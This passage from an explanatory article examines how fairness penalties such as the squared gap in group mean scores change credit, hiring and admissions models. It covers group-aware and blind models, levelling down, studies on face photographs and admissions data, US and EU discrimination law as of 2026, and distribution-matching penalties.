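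Adjusting by group can still be better than the alternative. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argue that a fair system should treat similar people similarly, and they consider what happens if it must also give two groups equal outcomes. In their example, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and nearly all its members have low credit scores, while most of the majority have high ones. Equal outcomes require the lender to show the good loan offer to the minority about as often as to the majority. Majority members with low credit scores resemble the minority, so they must see the good offer as often too. Everybody then gets the same chance of seeing each offer, and credit scores no longer matter. Here, the insistence on ignoring group produces the constant solution. Dwork and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement of similar treatment between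 the groups and kept it within each one, a condition that equal shifts also meet.

*An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) gives a similar solution for the demanding form of demographic parity. The best group-aware rule under squared error finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the scores at that rank in both groups, and averages the two, weighted by group size. Ada and Cleo are both at the top of their groups, so each gets 0.80, the average of 0.90 and 0.70. Ben and Dev each get 0.50, the average of 0.60 and 0.40. These scores match the equal-shifts column, but they would differ if one group's scores were more spread out than the other's.

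Experiments support the view that such rules keep most of a model's predictive power. Chzhen and colleagues applied a method of this kind to a random forest, which averages many decision trees, using data from a US survey of young people (the NLSY). The largest gap between the groups in the share of people below any given score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the mean squared error rose from 0.055 to 0.064. An ordinary linear model with no fairness condition had an error of 0.153. A constant score could hardly do better, because a linear model can produce one by setting its weights to zero, so the adjusted forest's scores were far from constant.

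### What happens outside the ideal case

The derivation assumes that training finds the true minimum, but real training sometimes doesn't. Something like the third premise held when Troxell and colleagues' neural networks put every business in the same class. Noise in small batches also makes the premise more likely to hold.

Developers can also choose among many debiasing methods, which may change decisions for different people. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) trained models on five standard datasets using several methods, tuning them to reach similar accuracy and fairness. For each method, they identified the people whose decisions differed from those of an ordinary model. Of everyone whose decision changed under at least one method, fewer than 9% had it changed by all of them. For the methods aimed at demographic parity, the figure on a credit dataset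 was below 2%.

Even a single method could change the decisions for different people from run to run, depending on the random numbers used to start training. One method tested on the Adult census data used adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict people's group from the first model's output. It changed the decisions for 11.6% of people in an average run, but only 4.2% had their decisions changed in all ten runs. For another method, the figures were 18.9% and 0.06%.

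None of these methods was the squared-gap penalty, and the overlap measure is strict, since one unusual method is enough to make it small. The results are still good evidence for the second premise, because very different treatments of individuals produced similar summary figures. They also give some support to the reply to the third premise. A method that sets a separate cut-off for each group changed 8.6% of decisions on Adult in an average run, and 8.5% of decisions changed in every run. Separate cut-offs affect decisions in the same way as an equal shift of every score in a group. For example, lowering every score in group 1 by 0.08, raising every score in group 0 by 0.08 and approving people above 0.50 gives the same decisions as leaving the scores alone and using cut-offs of 0.58 for group 1 and 0.42 for group 0.

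### Equal rates with careless selection

Dwork and colleagues described a more malicious way to satisfy a condition on group averages, which they call a self-fulfilling prophecy. An organisation that wants to discriminate against a group in future could deliberately select its unqualified members now. Acceptance rates would be equal, but the people selected would do badly, and their record would seem to justify rejecting the group later. Dwork and colleagues also mention a milder variant that apparently occurs in hiring, where firms that expect an audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

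A scoring model with a squared-gap penalty could in principle do the same, as the order-reversed column in the first table shows. The reply is that this kind of selection is inaccurate, so it raises the loss. Favier and Calders (2024) proved a version of this in *Cherry on the Cake*. They say a model cherry-picks if it accepts one person and refuses another from the same group who was more likely to succeed. They proved that when a developer penalises the acceptance-rate gap, there is always a best model that does not cherry-pick, under any reasonable measure of performance.

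If a model approves Dev and refuses Cleo, reversing the two decisions leaves Group 0's acceptance rate, and therefore the penalty, unchanged. But the lender now has a customer with a 70% chance of repaying instead of one with a 40% chance. The same reasoning applies to swapping their scores, which leaves the gap between the group means unchanged.

It fails for some other fairness measures, which is a point in favour of penalties on simple averages. Favier and Calders give the example of a college that must equalise precision, the share of admitted students who go on to do well, between men and women. Suppose that precision is 70% for men, and that 90 of the 100 women admitted would graduate. The college could bring the women's figure down to 70% by lowering the bar and admitting another 200 women who each have a 60% chance of graduating, or by admitting 29 women who are certain to drop out.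 A college that wants to limit the extra teaching will prefer to admit the 29. Favier and Calders proved that, for a broad class of measures that includes precision, there are populations and performance goals for which every best model cherry-picks.

The reassurance about acceptance rates depends on the model estimating each person's chances correctly. A firm that has mostly hired from group 1 may have thousands of useful records for that group and only a few dozen for group 0. Its model will then rank people in group 0 poorly, and raising all their scores by the same amount won't change the ranking. The firm will accept equal shares of both groups but choose well from group 1 and badly from group 0. This happens without anyone intending it, and neither the penalty nor the theorem prevents it.

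An auditor who looks only at the gap would miss both the malicious version and the accidental one. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) suggests two further checks, which treat the original model's scores as correct. One is the rank correlation, within each group, between people's scores before and after the fairness adjustment. For an equal shift it is 1, the maximum. The other counts decisions that moved the wrong way, such as members of the favoured group who were rejected under the original model but accepted under the adjusted one. Equal shifts produce none of these at a fixed cut-off, because every score in group 1 falls and every score in group 0 rises. Neither check can detect the problem at the firm with too few records, because its original scores were already bad. To detect that problem, an auditor has to compare how well the scores predict outcomes in each group.

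### When a penalty changes the decision

Applicants care about decisions more than scores, and a penalty can change one without changing the other. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (Finocchiaro, 2023) examines when adding a penalty changes the best decision. It proves a theorem for a finite set of possible decisions, such as approve and refuse. Under some technical conditions, a penalty leaves the best decisions unchanged for every possible population only if the penalty is the same whatever the lender decides, or if minimising it alone would lead to the same decisions as minimising the loss.

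A penalty on the absolute gap in acceptance rates meets neither condition. It is zero when everybody is approved or everybody is refused, whatever their chances of repaying. The penalty must therefore change the best decisions for some populations. The theorem does not cover the squared mean gap, because that penalty applies to continuous scores, but the formulas above similarly show that the best scores change whenever the original gap is not zero.

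Finocchiaro's simplest example has one applicant from each group. Let their chances of repaying be a and b, with a above one half and b below it. Without a penalty, the lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second. With a penalty weight of λ, approving the second applicant as well raises the expected error by (1 − 2b)/2 and saves λ. Refusing the first raises it by (2a − 1)/2 and also saves λ. Different decisions therefore remain best only if

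a > ½ + λ and b < ½ − λ.

Otherwise the lender should approve both applicants if a + b is more than 1 and refuse both if it is less. With λ = 0.15, the lender approves both applicants if their chances are 0.60 and 0.45. If the second applicant's chance is 0.35 instead, the lender refuses both, so the first applicant loses the loan because the other applicant's chance is lower.

In other populations the penalty has no effect on decisions. Finocchiaro tested several fairness penalties on a German lending dataset, with age as the sensitive attribute, and found little difference at any weight. Among people aged 25 or over, 72.8% had the good outcome, against 57.8% of younger people. Both figures are above one half, so the average member of either group gets a loan with or without a penalty. Under the squared-error formula with λ = 1, the squared-gap penalty would still lower the older group's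 average score to about 0.70 and raise the younger group's to about 0.68.

### Levelling down

The loan that one applicant lost in the two-person example is a small case of what Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call levelling down, which means making a better-off group worse off to achieve equality when this was not necessary to help anyone else. They trace it to the same looseness as in the second premise, that equal acceptance rates can mean accepting everyone, no one or any share in between. Developers then choose the most accurate model among those that are equal enough, and changing the least certain cases in both groups loses the least accuracy. Taking some approvals away from the better-off group and giving some to the other therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group all the way.

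Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn on the Adult data, enforcing demographic parity raised the rate of favourable predictions for women and lowered it for men. An example from IBM's toolkit, on German credit data, showed the same pattern. They add that standard reports usually give only the difference between the groups' rates, not the rates themselves, which conceals the losses.

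The problem with this is clearest in medicine. The argument's main example is a system that flags patients at risk of lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose the hospital has done all it reasonably can to catch more cases among Black patients. It could still close the remaining gap by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk. More cancers would go undetected, and no Black patient would be better off.

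The squared-gap penalty shares this tendency in a limited form. With a group-aware model and squared error, the overall average score does not fall, so the penalty cannot make every group worse off. It does lower the better-off group's scores, because closing the gap from both sides adds less error than raising only the worse-off group, group 0. For groups of equal size with a gap of 0.20, moving each group by 0.10 adds 0.01 to the mean squared error, while raising group 0 by the full 0.20 adds 0.02. The difference depends on the size of the groups. If group 0 is a tenth of the population, raising it alone adds 0.0040, while raising it by 0.18 and lowering group 1 by 0.02 adds 0.0036.

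Whether group 1's loss is needless depends on what the scores are for. A lender with money for exactly 1,000 loans cannot approve more people from one group without refusing some from the other, but a hospital that can afford more scans can add them for one group without cutting any for the other.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with minimum rates, so that every group must reach some acceptable level and no group has to come down. A developer could easily apply this idea to average scores by penalising how far a group's mean falls below a floor, say 0.60, instead of how far it is from the other group's mean. In the example with averages of 0.60 and 0.40, the penalty would push group 0's average up and leave group 1's alone. This would reduce accuracy more than penalising the gap, and somebody would have to choose and defend the floor, which a demand for equality avoids.

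They also warn of a worse possibility than levelling down. When a model cannot reliably identify people's groups, it cannot limit its changes to one group, and the gap may close because results fall for everyone. They cite Zietlow and colleagues' analysis of fairness methods in computer vision, in which most methods narrowed the gap in recall (the share of true cases detected) by lowering average recall in every group.

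## What happens when the model is not told the group

A model that is not told the group must give the same score to any two people with the same features, so it cannot narrow the gap by shifting every score in a group by the same amount, as a group-aware model does. It can still reduce the squared-gap penalty. Under squared error, the best way to do so is to shift each person's score according to how much their features resemble those of group 1, which moves the scores of some members of each group in the wrong direction.

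### Moving people by resemblance

Suppose two groups are the same size and group 1 has the higher mean score. Among past borrowers, 100 have identical features, 80 of them from group 1 and 20 from group 0. A model that isn't told the group gives all 100 the same score. The penalty pushes that score down for the 80 and up for the 20, so the pushes partly cancel, leaving the same downward push as 60 members of group 1 alone would produce. If the features were equally common in both groups, the pushes would cancel completely.

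The share of group 1 among people with the same features is the propensity score, b(x), the probability that a person with features x belongs to group 1. (Some causal penalties use it too, for another purpose.) Group 1's mean score is the population average of score × b(x)/p₁, and group 0's is the average of score × (1 − b(x))/p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are again the groups' shares of the population. Subtracting one from the other gives

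mean gap = average of [score × (b(x) − p₁)/(p₀p₁)].

Let r be a person's original score from a blind model, r′ the new one and G the gap that remains. At the minimum, a slight change in any score must alter the squared error and the penalty by amounts that cancel, so

r′ = r − λG × (b(x) − p₁)/(p₀p₁).

People whose features are more typical of group 1 than average lose, and people whose features are less typical gain. If someone's features give no hint either way, b(x) equals p₁ and the score stays put. Putting the new scores into the formula for the gap gives

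G = original gap / (1 + λ × Var(b)/(p₀p₁)²),

where Var(b) is the variance of the propensity score across the population. If the features revealed everyone's group with certainty, b(x) would always be 0 or 1 and Var(b) would equal p₀p₁. Both formulas would then turn into the ones for a group-aware model.

Cross-entropy multiplies each shift by 2r′(1 − r′), as it did for the group-aware model. A linear regression follows the squared-error formula, with the best linear prediction of group membership in place of b(x). Because the regression has no coefficient on S to adjust, it has to change its weights on income, debts and anything else that differs between the groups.

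### A trait that four-fifths of one group have

Suppose the groups are equally large, and 80% of group 1 but only 20% of group 0 have a credit history longer than ten years. No other feature adds information about group membership. The propensity score is 0.8 for people with a long history and 0.2 for everyone else, so Var(b) is 0.3² = 0.09. With an original gap in mean scores of 0.20 and λ = 1, the remaining gap is 0.20/(1 + 0.09/0.0625), or about 0.082. Scores fall by 0.082 × 0.3/0.25, or about 0.098, for everyone with a long history and rise by the same amount for everyone else.

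| | Share of own group | Change, blind model | Change, aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, long history | 80% | −0.098 | −0.080 |
| Group 1, short history | 20% | +0.098 | −0.080 |
| Group 0, long history | 20% | −0.098 | +0.080 |
| Group 0, short history | 80% | +0.098 | +0.080 |

The penalty is meant to narrow group 1's lead, but it moves the scores of a fifth of each group the wrong way. Suppose Cleo, who is in group 0, has a long credit history, and Ben, who is in group 1, has a short one. Cleo's score falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and Ben's rises from 0.60 to 0.70, which puts Ben ahead of Cleo.

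The order within a group can change too. As λ grows and the gap closes, the shift approaches 0.167 in each direction. Cleo's score then falls to 0.53, while the score of Dev, who is in the same group but has a short history, rises from 0.40 to 0.57. The lender now ranks Dev above Cleo, although she was far more likely to repay by the original estimates.

In this example, a gap of 0.20 between the groups means that people with long histories originally scored 0.333 higher on average than people with short ones. Closing the gap removes that entire difference, even if a long history is an excellent sign that someone will repay. The objection that training may disregard relevant facts about people was weak against a group-aware model, but it is much stronger against a blind one, which can close the gap only by discounting facts that differ between the groups.

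The damage depends on how much the features reveal about group membership. The share of the variation in group membership that the features explain is Var(b)/(p₀p₁), which is 0.36 in this example. To close the same gap, a blind model needs a mean squared change in scores about 2.8 times (1/0.36) as large as an aware model does. The figures below are for equally large groups and different amounts of information.

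| What the features reveal about group | Share explained | People moved the wrong way | Mean squared change relative to aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak hints (area under the curve 0.65) | 0.07 | 39% | 14 times |
| The credit-history trait | 0.36 | 20% | 2.8 times |
| A feature that is right 98% of the time | 0.92 | 2% | 1.1 times |
| Group membership itself | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The first row uses the gender figure from *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* and assumes that the combined hints follow a bell curve in each group. On credit data like that, a model that is not told gender would move the scores of almost two in five people in the wrong direction.

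The table also suggests that the developer has an odd incentive to add a feature that reveals group membership but has nothing to do with repayment, because such a feature makes the penalty easier to reduce.

### Hair length and graduate admissions

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley pointed out the same incentive in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), and used an invented hiring dataset to show what such a feature can do. They used the term "disparate learning process" for any method that uses the sensitive attribute in training but withholds it from the finished model. The squared-gap penalty is such a method when the model is not given the group.

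Their dataset had 2,000 simulated candidates. Past employers had hired purely on work experience, and men averaged about 11 years of it while women averaged about five. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The researchers trained a model with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, giving it experience and hair length but not sex. The model favoured long hair, which brought women's hiring rate to about 105% of men's. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience whom past employers would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

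Hair length is an unrealistic input for a hiring model, so Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. Faculty had judged whether each applicant was above the bar, and men and women had nearly the same admission rate. To simulate past bias, the researchers changed a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. The other features predicted gender only weakly (the area under the curve was 0.59), but the share of women varied somewhat by country and research interest. On the half of the data held back for testing, the constraint changed 43 predicted admissions to rejections. Five of the 43 were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

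Five is a small number, and the discrimination in the records was artificial, but the effect is in the direction the formula predicts and would matter more if it persisted. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, return to this case and note that the model reaches parity by favouring applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A woman who goes into machine learning is therefore penalised for choosing a field that few women choose. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that once applicants respond to such incentives, the method may worsen the injustice it was meant to correct.

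Lipton and colleagues also proved that, among all decision rules that keep the acceptance-rate gap within a given limit, the most accurate applies a separate cut-off to each group. A blind rule with the same acceptance rate in each group can at best match its accuracy. In the admissions data, women's predicted admission rate was 71.4% of men's without any correction. The constraint could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point.

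On four of five public datasets, separate cut-offs brought the ratio to about 100%, with accuracy at least equal to the constrained model's. On the fifth, an income dataset, the ratio reached 53% with separate cut-offs and 29% with the constrained model. A developer can also set separate cut-offs so that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a favourable decision.

These experiments used the covariance constraint instead of the squared-gap penalty, but in logistic regression the two affect the model in much the same way.

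### Proofs about the best blind predictor

Lipton and colleagues suspected that blind models under a fairness constraint work by estimating the missing attribute. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved it for the demanding form of demographic parity (identical score distributions). Under mild conditions, the most accurate blind predictor depends on only two things about a person. One is the original score, and the other is proportional to

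b(x)/p₁ − (1 − b(x))/p₀,

which equals (b(x) − p₁)/(p₀p₁), the multiplier in the squared-gap formula. Two people with the same original score and the same propensity score get the same new score, whatever else distinguishes them.

Divol and Gaucher also proved a result about order within groups. Suppose the original scores violate demographic parity and nobody's features reveal their group for certain. Then no blind predictor that satisfies demographic parity, whatever its accuracy, can keep everyone in each group in the original order without tying people whose original scores differed. If a predictor did, a conversion table for each group could recover the original scores from the new ones. Every combination of features occurs in both groups, so the two tables would have to agree. But the new scores have the same distribution in both groups, so a shared table would give the original scores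 the same distribution too, which contradicts the assumption that they violate demographic parity.

The squared-gap penalty requires less, so it doesn't always break the order. With a small λ, the shifts may be too small for anyone to overtake anyone else. At λ = 1 in the credit-history example, a person with a short history overtakes only people with long histories who were less than 0.197 ahead.

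*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) derives the best blind predictor for partial corrections, where a developer penalises the distance between the groups' score distributions instead of requiring them to match. One of its two penalties is the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores would have to move to make the distributions equal. The solution pairs each person whose features lean towards group 1 with someone whose features lean towards the other group. Rearranging its formula shows that each person's score moves by λ times the size of the same multiplier times the difference that remains between the pair's scores. The squared-gap penalty uses the overall mean gap in place of the pair's difference, so under squared error it moves everyone with the same propensity score by the same amount.

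Generali Lince and colleagues found that guessing each person's group and then applying the group-aware correction generally fails to equalise the distributions, because the guesses are too noisy. Their method instead uses the estimated group probabilities directly. On 20,649 law-school records and on data from 1,994 US communities, it came close to a group-aware method's trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024) likewise correct scores using each person's estimated group probability divided by the group's share of the population. A model that is not told the group therefore need not lose much accuracy when the features are informative, but the successful methods work by estimating group membership.

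### A test on photographs of faces

The derivation shows what a perfectly trained blind model would do. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested what real networks do, using the squared gap in mean scores as the penalty. They trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, on the CelebA photographs of faces. They took nine of the photographs' labels, such as "smiling", "young", "male" and "attractive", and paired each label the network could predict with each of the others as the sensitive attribute, which gave 72 pairs. For each pair they trained networks with 12 different penalty weights.

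They then froze each network and trained a simple linear model to predict the sensitive attribute from its last internal layer, the numbers from which the network calculates its score. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the attribute tended to become easier to predict as λ rose, and in 62 this trend was statistically significant. The trend in the one exception was not statistically significant. For networks that predicted whether a face carried the label "attractive", the accuracy with which the linear model predicted sex rose from about 90% to 98%. The researchers left out networks that had collapsed to nearly constant answers, so collapse does not explain the trend.

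A network can become more sensitive to sex internally without using sex to make decisions. To check whether it does, the researchers trained another network without a fairness penalty and gave it two outputs, one for the original task and one for the sensitive attribute. They then looked for a weighted sum of the two outputs that would reproduce a penalised network's decisions. For the "attractive" task, the sum agreed with the penalised network about as often as a second penalised network trained from a different random start did.

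The theory predicts this form. The researchers trained the second output with squared error, so ideally it equals b(x). For small shifts, the cross-entropy formula amounts to subtracting a multiple of b(x) from the logit and adding a constant, which is a weighted sum of this kind.

The weighted sum also let them test the effect of changing a person's apparent sex. They replaced each person's second output with the median value for the other sex and counted how many decisions changed. For the network with the smallest acceptance-rate gap, about 30% of decisions changed. Retraining with a new random start changed only about 7%, so chance differences between networks cannot account for the result.

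The penalty also did not reliably make large reductions in the acceptance-rate gap. With sex as the sensitive attribute, it halved the gap on five of eight prediction tasks and cut it by 80% on only one. The two-output method and separate cut-offs achieved both reductions on all eight. Where the penalty did work, its accuracy was similar to theirs. It may have fallen short partly because it targets mean scores, while the researchers measured acceptance rates. The batches also held only 64 photographs, few enough for noise to matter when λ is large.

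Lohaus and colleagues conclude that some fairness methods treat people differently by group on some datasets, but that this need not be true of every method that enforces demographic parity. They do not expect it of methods that train a network to remove group information from its internal layers. On the "smiling" task, the gap narrowed only from 0.15 to 0.10, and the number of changed decisions was hard to distinguish from the effect of retraining. Because retraining itself changes some decisions, the researchers also could not show that sex had decided any particular person's outcome.

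Photographs are also an extreme case, because they reveal sex almost perfectly. A network trained on them can come close to the group-aware solution and move few people the wrong way. A lender's data usually reveal less, so the lender's model would be less like a group-aware model, but it would make more of the mistakes that affected Cleo and the short-haired women.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

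US discrimination law has two main tests. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral practice that harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification. A large gap in mean scores can be a sign of disparate impact. The legal question is whether training a model to reduce that gap is disparate treatment.

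Using a group-aware model in hiring appears to conflict with US law. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even as affirmative action. Lowering every score in one group has the same effect as setting a different cut-off for that group.

Lohaus and colleagues argue that blind models, which developers often present as a way to avoid disparate treatment, in many cases do not avoid it. A decision based on inferred race or sex can still be disparate treatment. Their two-output model openly infers the attribute and adjusts scores accordingly, and penalised networks make nearly the same decisions. Courts judge treatment partly by systematic patterns in decisions, so they should judge the penalised networks the same way. Lipton and colleagues take a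 similar view when other features fully reveal the group, and warn that withholding the attribute may satisfy a technical definition without satisfying the law.

Some lawyers think building equality into training is the safest course, because nobody changes a finished score on account of race. Others think using race in training already shows an intention to treat races differently. A developer could also dispute the comparison between people with equal original scores. If the outcomes in the training data were biased, two people with the same score may not be in the same position, and treating them differently could correct an error. This defence needs evidence of that bias, which the penalty does not supply.

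### Enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact, the doctrine that gave many developers their legal reason to narrow a gap between groups. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation that opposes the change, traces it to an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then rewrote Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with effect from July 21, 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new version eliminates the disparate-impact test and restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders have used to extend credit to disadvantaged groups. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped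 enforcing disparate-impact claims.

The change in lending rules may not last. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the Act. State law also still matters, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict anti-discrimination rules.

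The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted in June 2026 to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. The Supreme Court decisions that permit some such programmes still stand, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes. But employers can no longer defend themselves by saying that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The Commission also planned to rescind its guidelines on selection tests. National Law Review reported that the Commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The employment law firm Littler points out that workers can still bring claims of either kind under federal and state law.

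US lenders and employers therefore face less pressure from federal agencies to narrow a gap, but the ban on disparate treatment remains and officials are more suspicious of measures that take account of group. A squared-gap penalty leaves a clear record that the developer used race or sex in training. Separate cut-offs for each group would be more accurate and easier to explain, but they are a more obvious target for a legal challenge.

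EU law gives organisations more latitude to correct indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, as Lohaus and colleagues note. The difficulty there arises during training, when the penalty needs group labels. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits organisations from processing data on race, ethnic origin, religion or health, with limited exceptions, but this prohibition does not cover sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment software. They may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they follow safeguards on security, access and deletion.

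## What equal averages leave unequal

Suppose two groups both have an average score of 0.50, and the scores in each follow a bell curve. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, is 0.10 in group 1 and 0.20 in group 0. The squared-gap penalty is zero because the averages are equal. But a lender that approves people who score above 0.70 will approve 2.3% of group 1 and 15.9% of group 0, because 0.70 is two standard deviations above the average in group 1 and one in group 0. Lowering the cut-off to 0.30 reverses the advantage, and the lender approves 97.7% of group 1 and 84.1% of group 0.

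The spread of scores can differ between groups simply because the model has less information about one of them. If most people in group 1 have short credit files, an accurate model will score those people fairly close to the group's average, because it has little data to tell them apart.

The squared-gap penalty can make a difference in spread matter more. Suppose that before training with the penalty, group 1 averaged 0.60 and group 0 averaged 0.40, with the same standard deviations as in the opening example. At a cut-off of 0.70, the lender approved 15.9% of group 1 and 6.7% of group 0, a gap of 9 percentage points. A group-aware model with squared error closes the mean gap by shifting all the scores in each group by the same amount, which leaves the spreads unchanged. This produces the two groups in the opening example, where the approval gap is nearly 14 points in the other direction.

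To equalise approval rates at every cut-off, the model must match the groups' spreads as well as their means. The adjustment with the smallest squared error gives both groups a standard deviation of 0.15, and the lender then approves 9.1% of each.

### Separating means from spreads

Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models Under Demographic Parity Constraint*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, give a formula for these two parts. They measure unfairness by the smallest mean squared change in scores that would give every group the same distribution. For a linear model whose features follow bell curves within each group,

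unfairness = variance of the group means + variance of the group standard deviations.

With two groups, the first term is the squared-gap penalty multiplied by p₀p₁. The second term, which the penalty omits, is p₀p₁ × (difference in standard deviations)². In the lending example, the mean term for the original scores is 0.25 × 0.20² = 0.0100 and the spread term is 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025. Closing the mean gap therefore removes four-fifths of the unfairness by this measure, and the remaining fifth produces the 14-point gap in approvals.

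The mean term has three parts. One comes from the model's coefficient on S, one from differences in the groups' average features, and one from the interaction between these two, which can be negative. If a linear regression closes the gap in mean scores by adjusting its coefficient on S, the interaction cancels the other two parts, so the mean term is zero even though the model uses group membership directly.

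Tierny and colleagues tested a correction for both means and spreads on records of more than 130,000 intensive-care patients, predicting a blood-pressure reading with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. The largest difference between groups in the share of patients whose prediction fell below any given value dropped from 0.15 to 0.03, while the typical prediction error rose only from 10.3 to 10.4. An older method that averages the groups' intercepts left a difference of 0.14. Another, which also allows for different average features but assumes equal spreads, left 0.13 and raised the error to 12.5. Much of the disparity in these data seems to lie in the spreads. On crime rates in US communities, the new method cut the difference from 0.61 to 0.12 but raised the error more, by about a quarter.

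### Penalties that use more than the mean

One of the penalties that Kamishima and colleagues introduced for recommender systems in 2018 treats each group's predicted ratings as a bell curve and measures the Bhattacharyya distance between the two curves:

(mean gap)² / [4 × (var₁ + var₀)] + ½ ln[(var₁ + var₀) / (2 × sd₁ × sd₀)].

The first part is the squared difference between the group means relative to the spread of the ratings, and the second part is zero only if the groups' standard deviations are equal. Computing a variance takes little more work than computing a mean.

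Matching means and variances doesn't guarantee equal acceptance rates. Suppose half of one group score 0.30 and half score 0.70, while four-fifths of the other group score 0.40 and one-fifth score 0.90. Both groups average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. A cut-off of 0.60 accepts 50% of the first group and 20% of the second, and a cut-off of 0.80 accepts none of the first and 20% of the second.

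Wasserstein distances detect such differences by ranking each group's members by score and comparing people at the same rank across groups. The simplest version, W₁, averages the absolute differences. It also equals the average absolute gap in acceptance rates over all cut-offs, so an advantage at one cut-off cannot cancel a disadvantage at another. W₁ is 0.18 for the two groups just described. W₂ averages the squared differences and takes the square root. When each person has one score, computing these distances requires only sorting, which is fast, but each group needs enough people to represent the full range of ranks.

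Kernel distances compare pairs of people instead. The developer chooses a kernel, a function that gives two equal scores a similarity of 1 and distant scores a similarity near 0. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is

average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 0 − 2 × average similarity across groups.

In the opening example, with a bell-shaped kernel of width 0.10, the three average similarities are 0.577, 0.333 and 0.408, so the formula gives 0.094. If similarity were just the product of the two scores, the formula would reduce to the squared mean gap.

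The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, which Liu and colleagues proposed in December 2025, takes the logarithm of each average before combining them in the same way. Its value in the example is 0.144. Both penalties compare every pair of people in a batch, so doubling the batch size quadruples the computation. The developer also has to choose the kernel's width for both.

| Penalty | Value in the opening example | What it can miss | Main cost |
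|---|---|---|---|
| Squared mean gap | 0 | Everything except the means | Two averages |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.112 | Shape beyond mean and spread | Two averages and two variances |
| W₂, squared | 0.010 | Nothing about the two distributions | Sorting |
| MMD, squared | 0.094 | Nothing, with a bell-shaped kernel | Every pair of people |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 0.144 | Nothing, with a bell-shaped kernel | Every pair of people |

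The units differ, so only the zero is comparable with the other rows.

Liu and colleagues support their penalty with a proof that, for bell curves, the Cauchy–Schwarz distance never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Their experiments matter more, because a developer can always raise λ to make up for a smaller value. They trained networks on the Adult census data to predict high incomes and averaged the results over ten splits of the data. The mean-gap penalty in this comparison used the absolute difference, not the squared one.

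| Adult data, men and women | No penalty | Mean-gap penalty | Cauchy–Schwarz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.6% | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| Gap in positive predictions (points) | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Same gap among actual high earners (points) | 8.4 | about 20 | 2.3 |

The mean-gap penalty did slightly better on the quantity it targets but much worse on the last row, which shows the difference between men and women in the chance of a correct prediction among people who actually had high incomes. The penalty more than doubled that difference. The same thing happened with sex in a larger census dataset. With race as the sensitive attribute, however, the penalty narrowed the difference between groups on both datasets, so it does not always cause this harm.

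### What the 2026 work guarantees

Recent papers on fair regression prove how close a model trained on limited data comes to the best possible fair one. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the demanding condition that every group has the same distribution of scores. Averaging the groups' scores at each rank is the best rule for cross-entropy as well as squared error. For other losses, such as those used to predict a median, the best predictor still converts ranks to scores with one curve that all groups share, but the curve may have no formula, and the method estimates it from data. Under certain smoothness conditions, the estimated predictor approaches the best fair one as the data grow.

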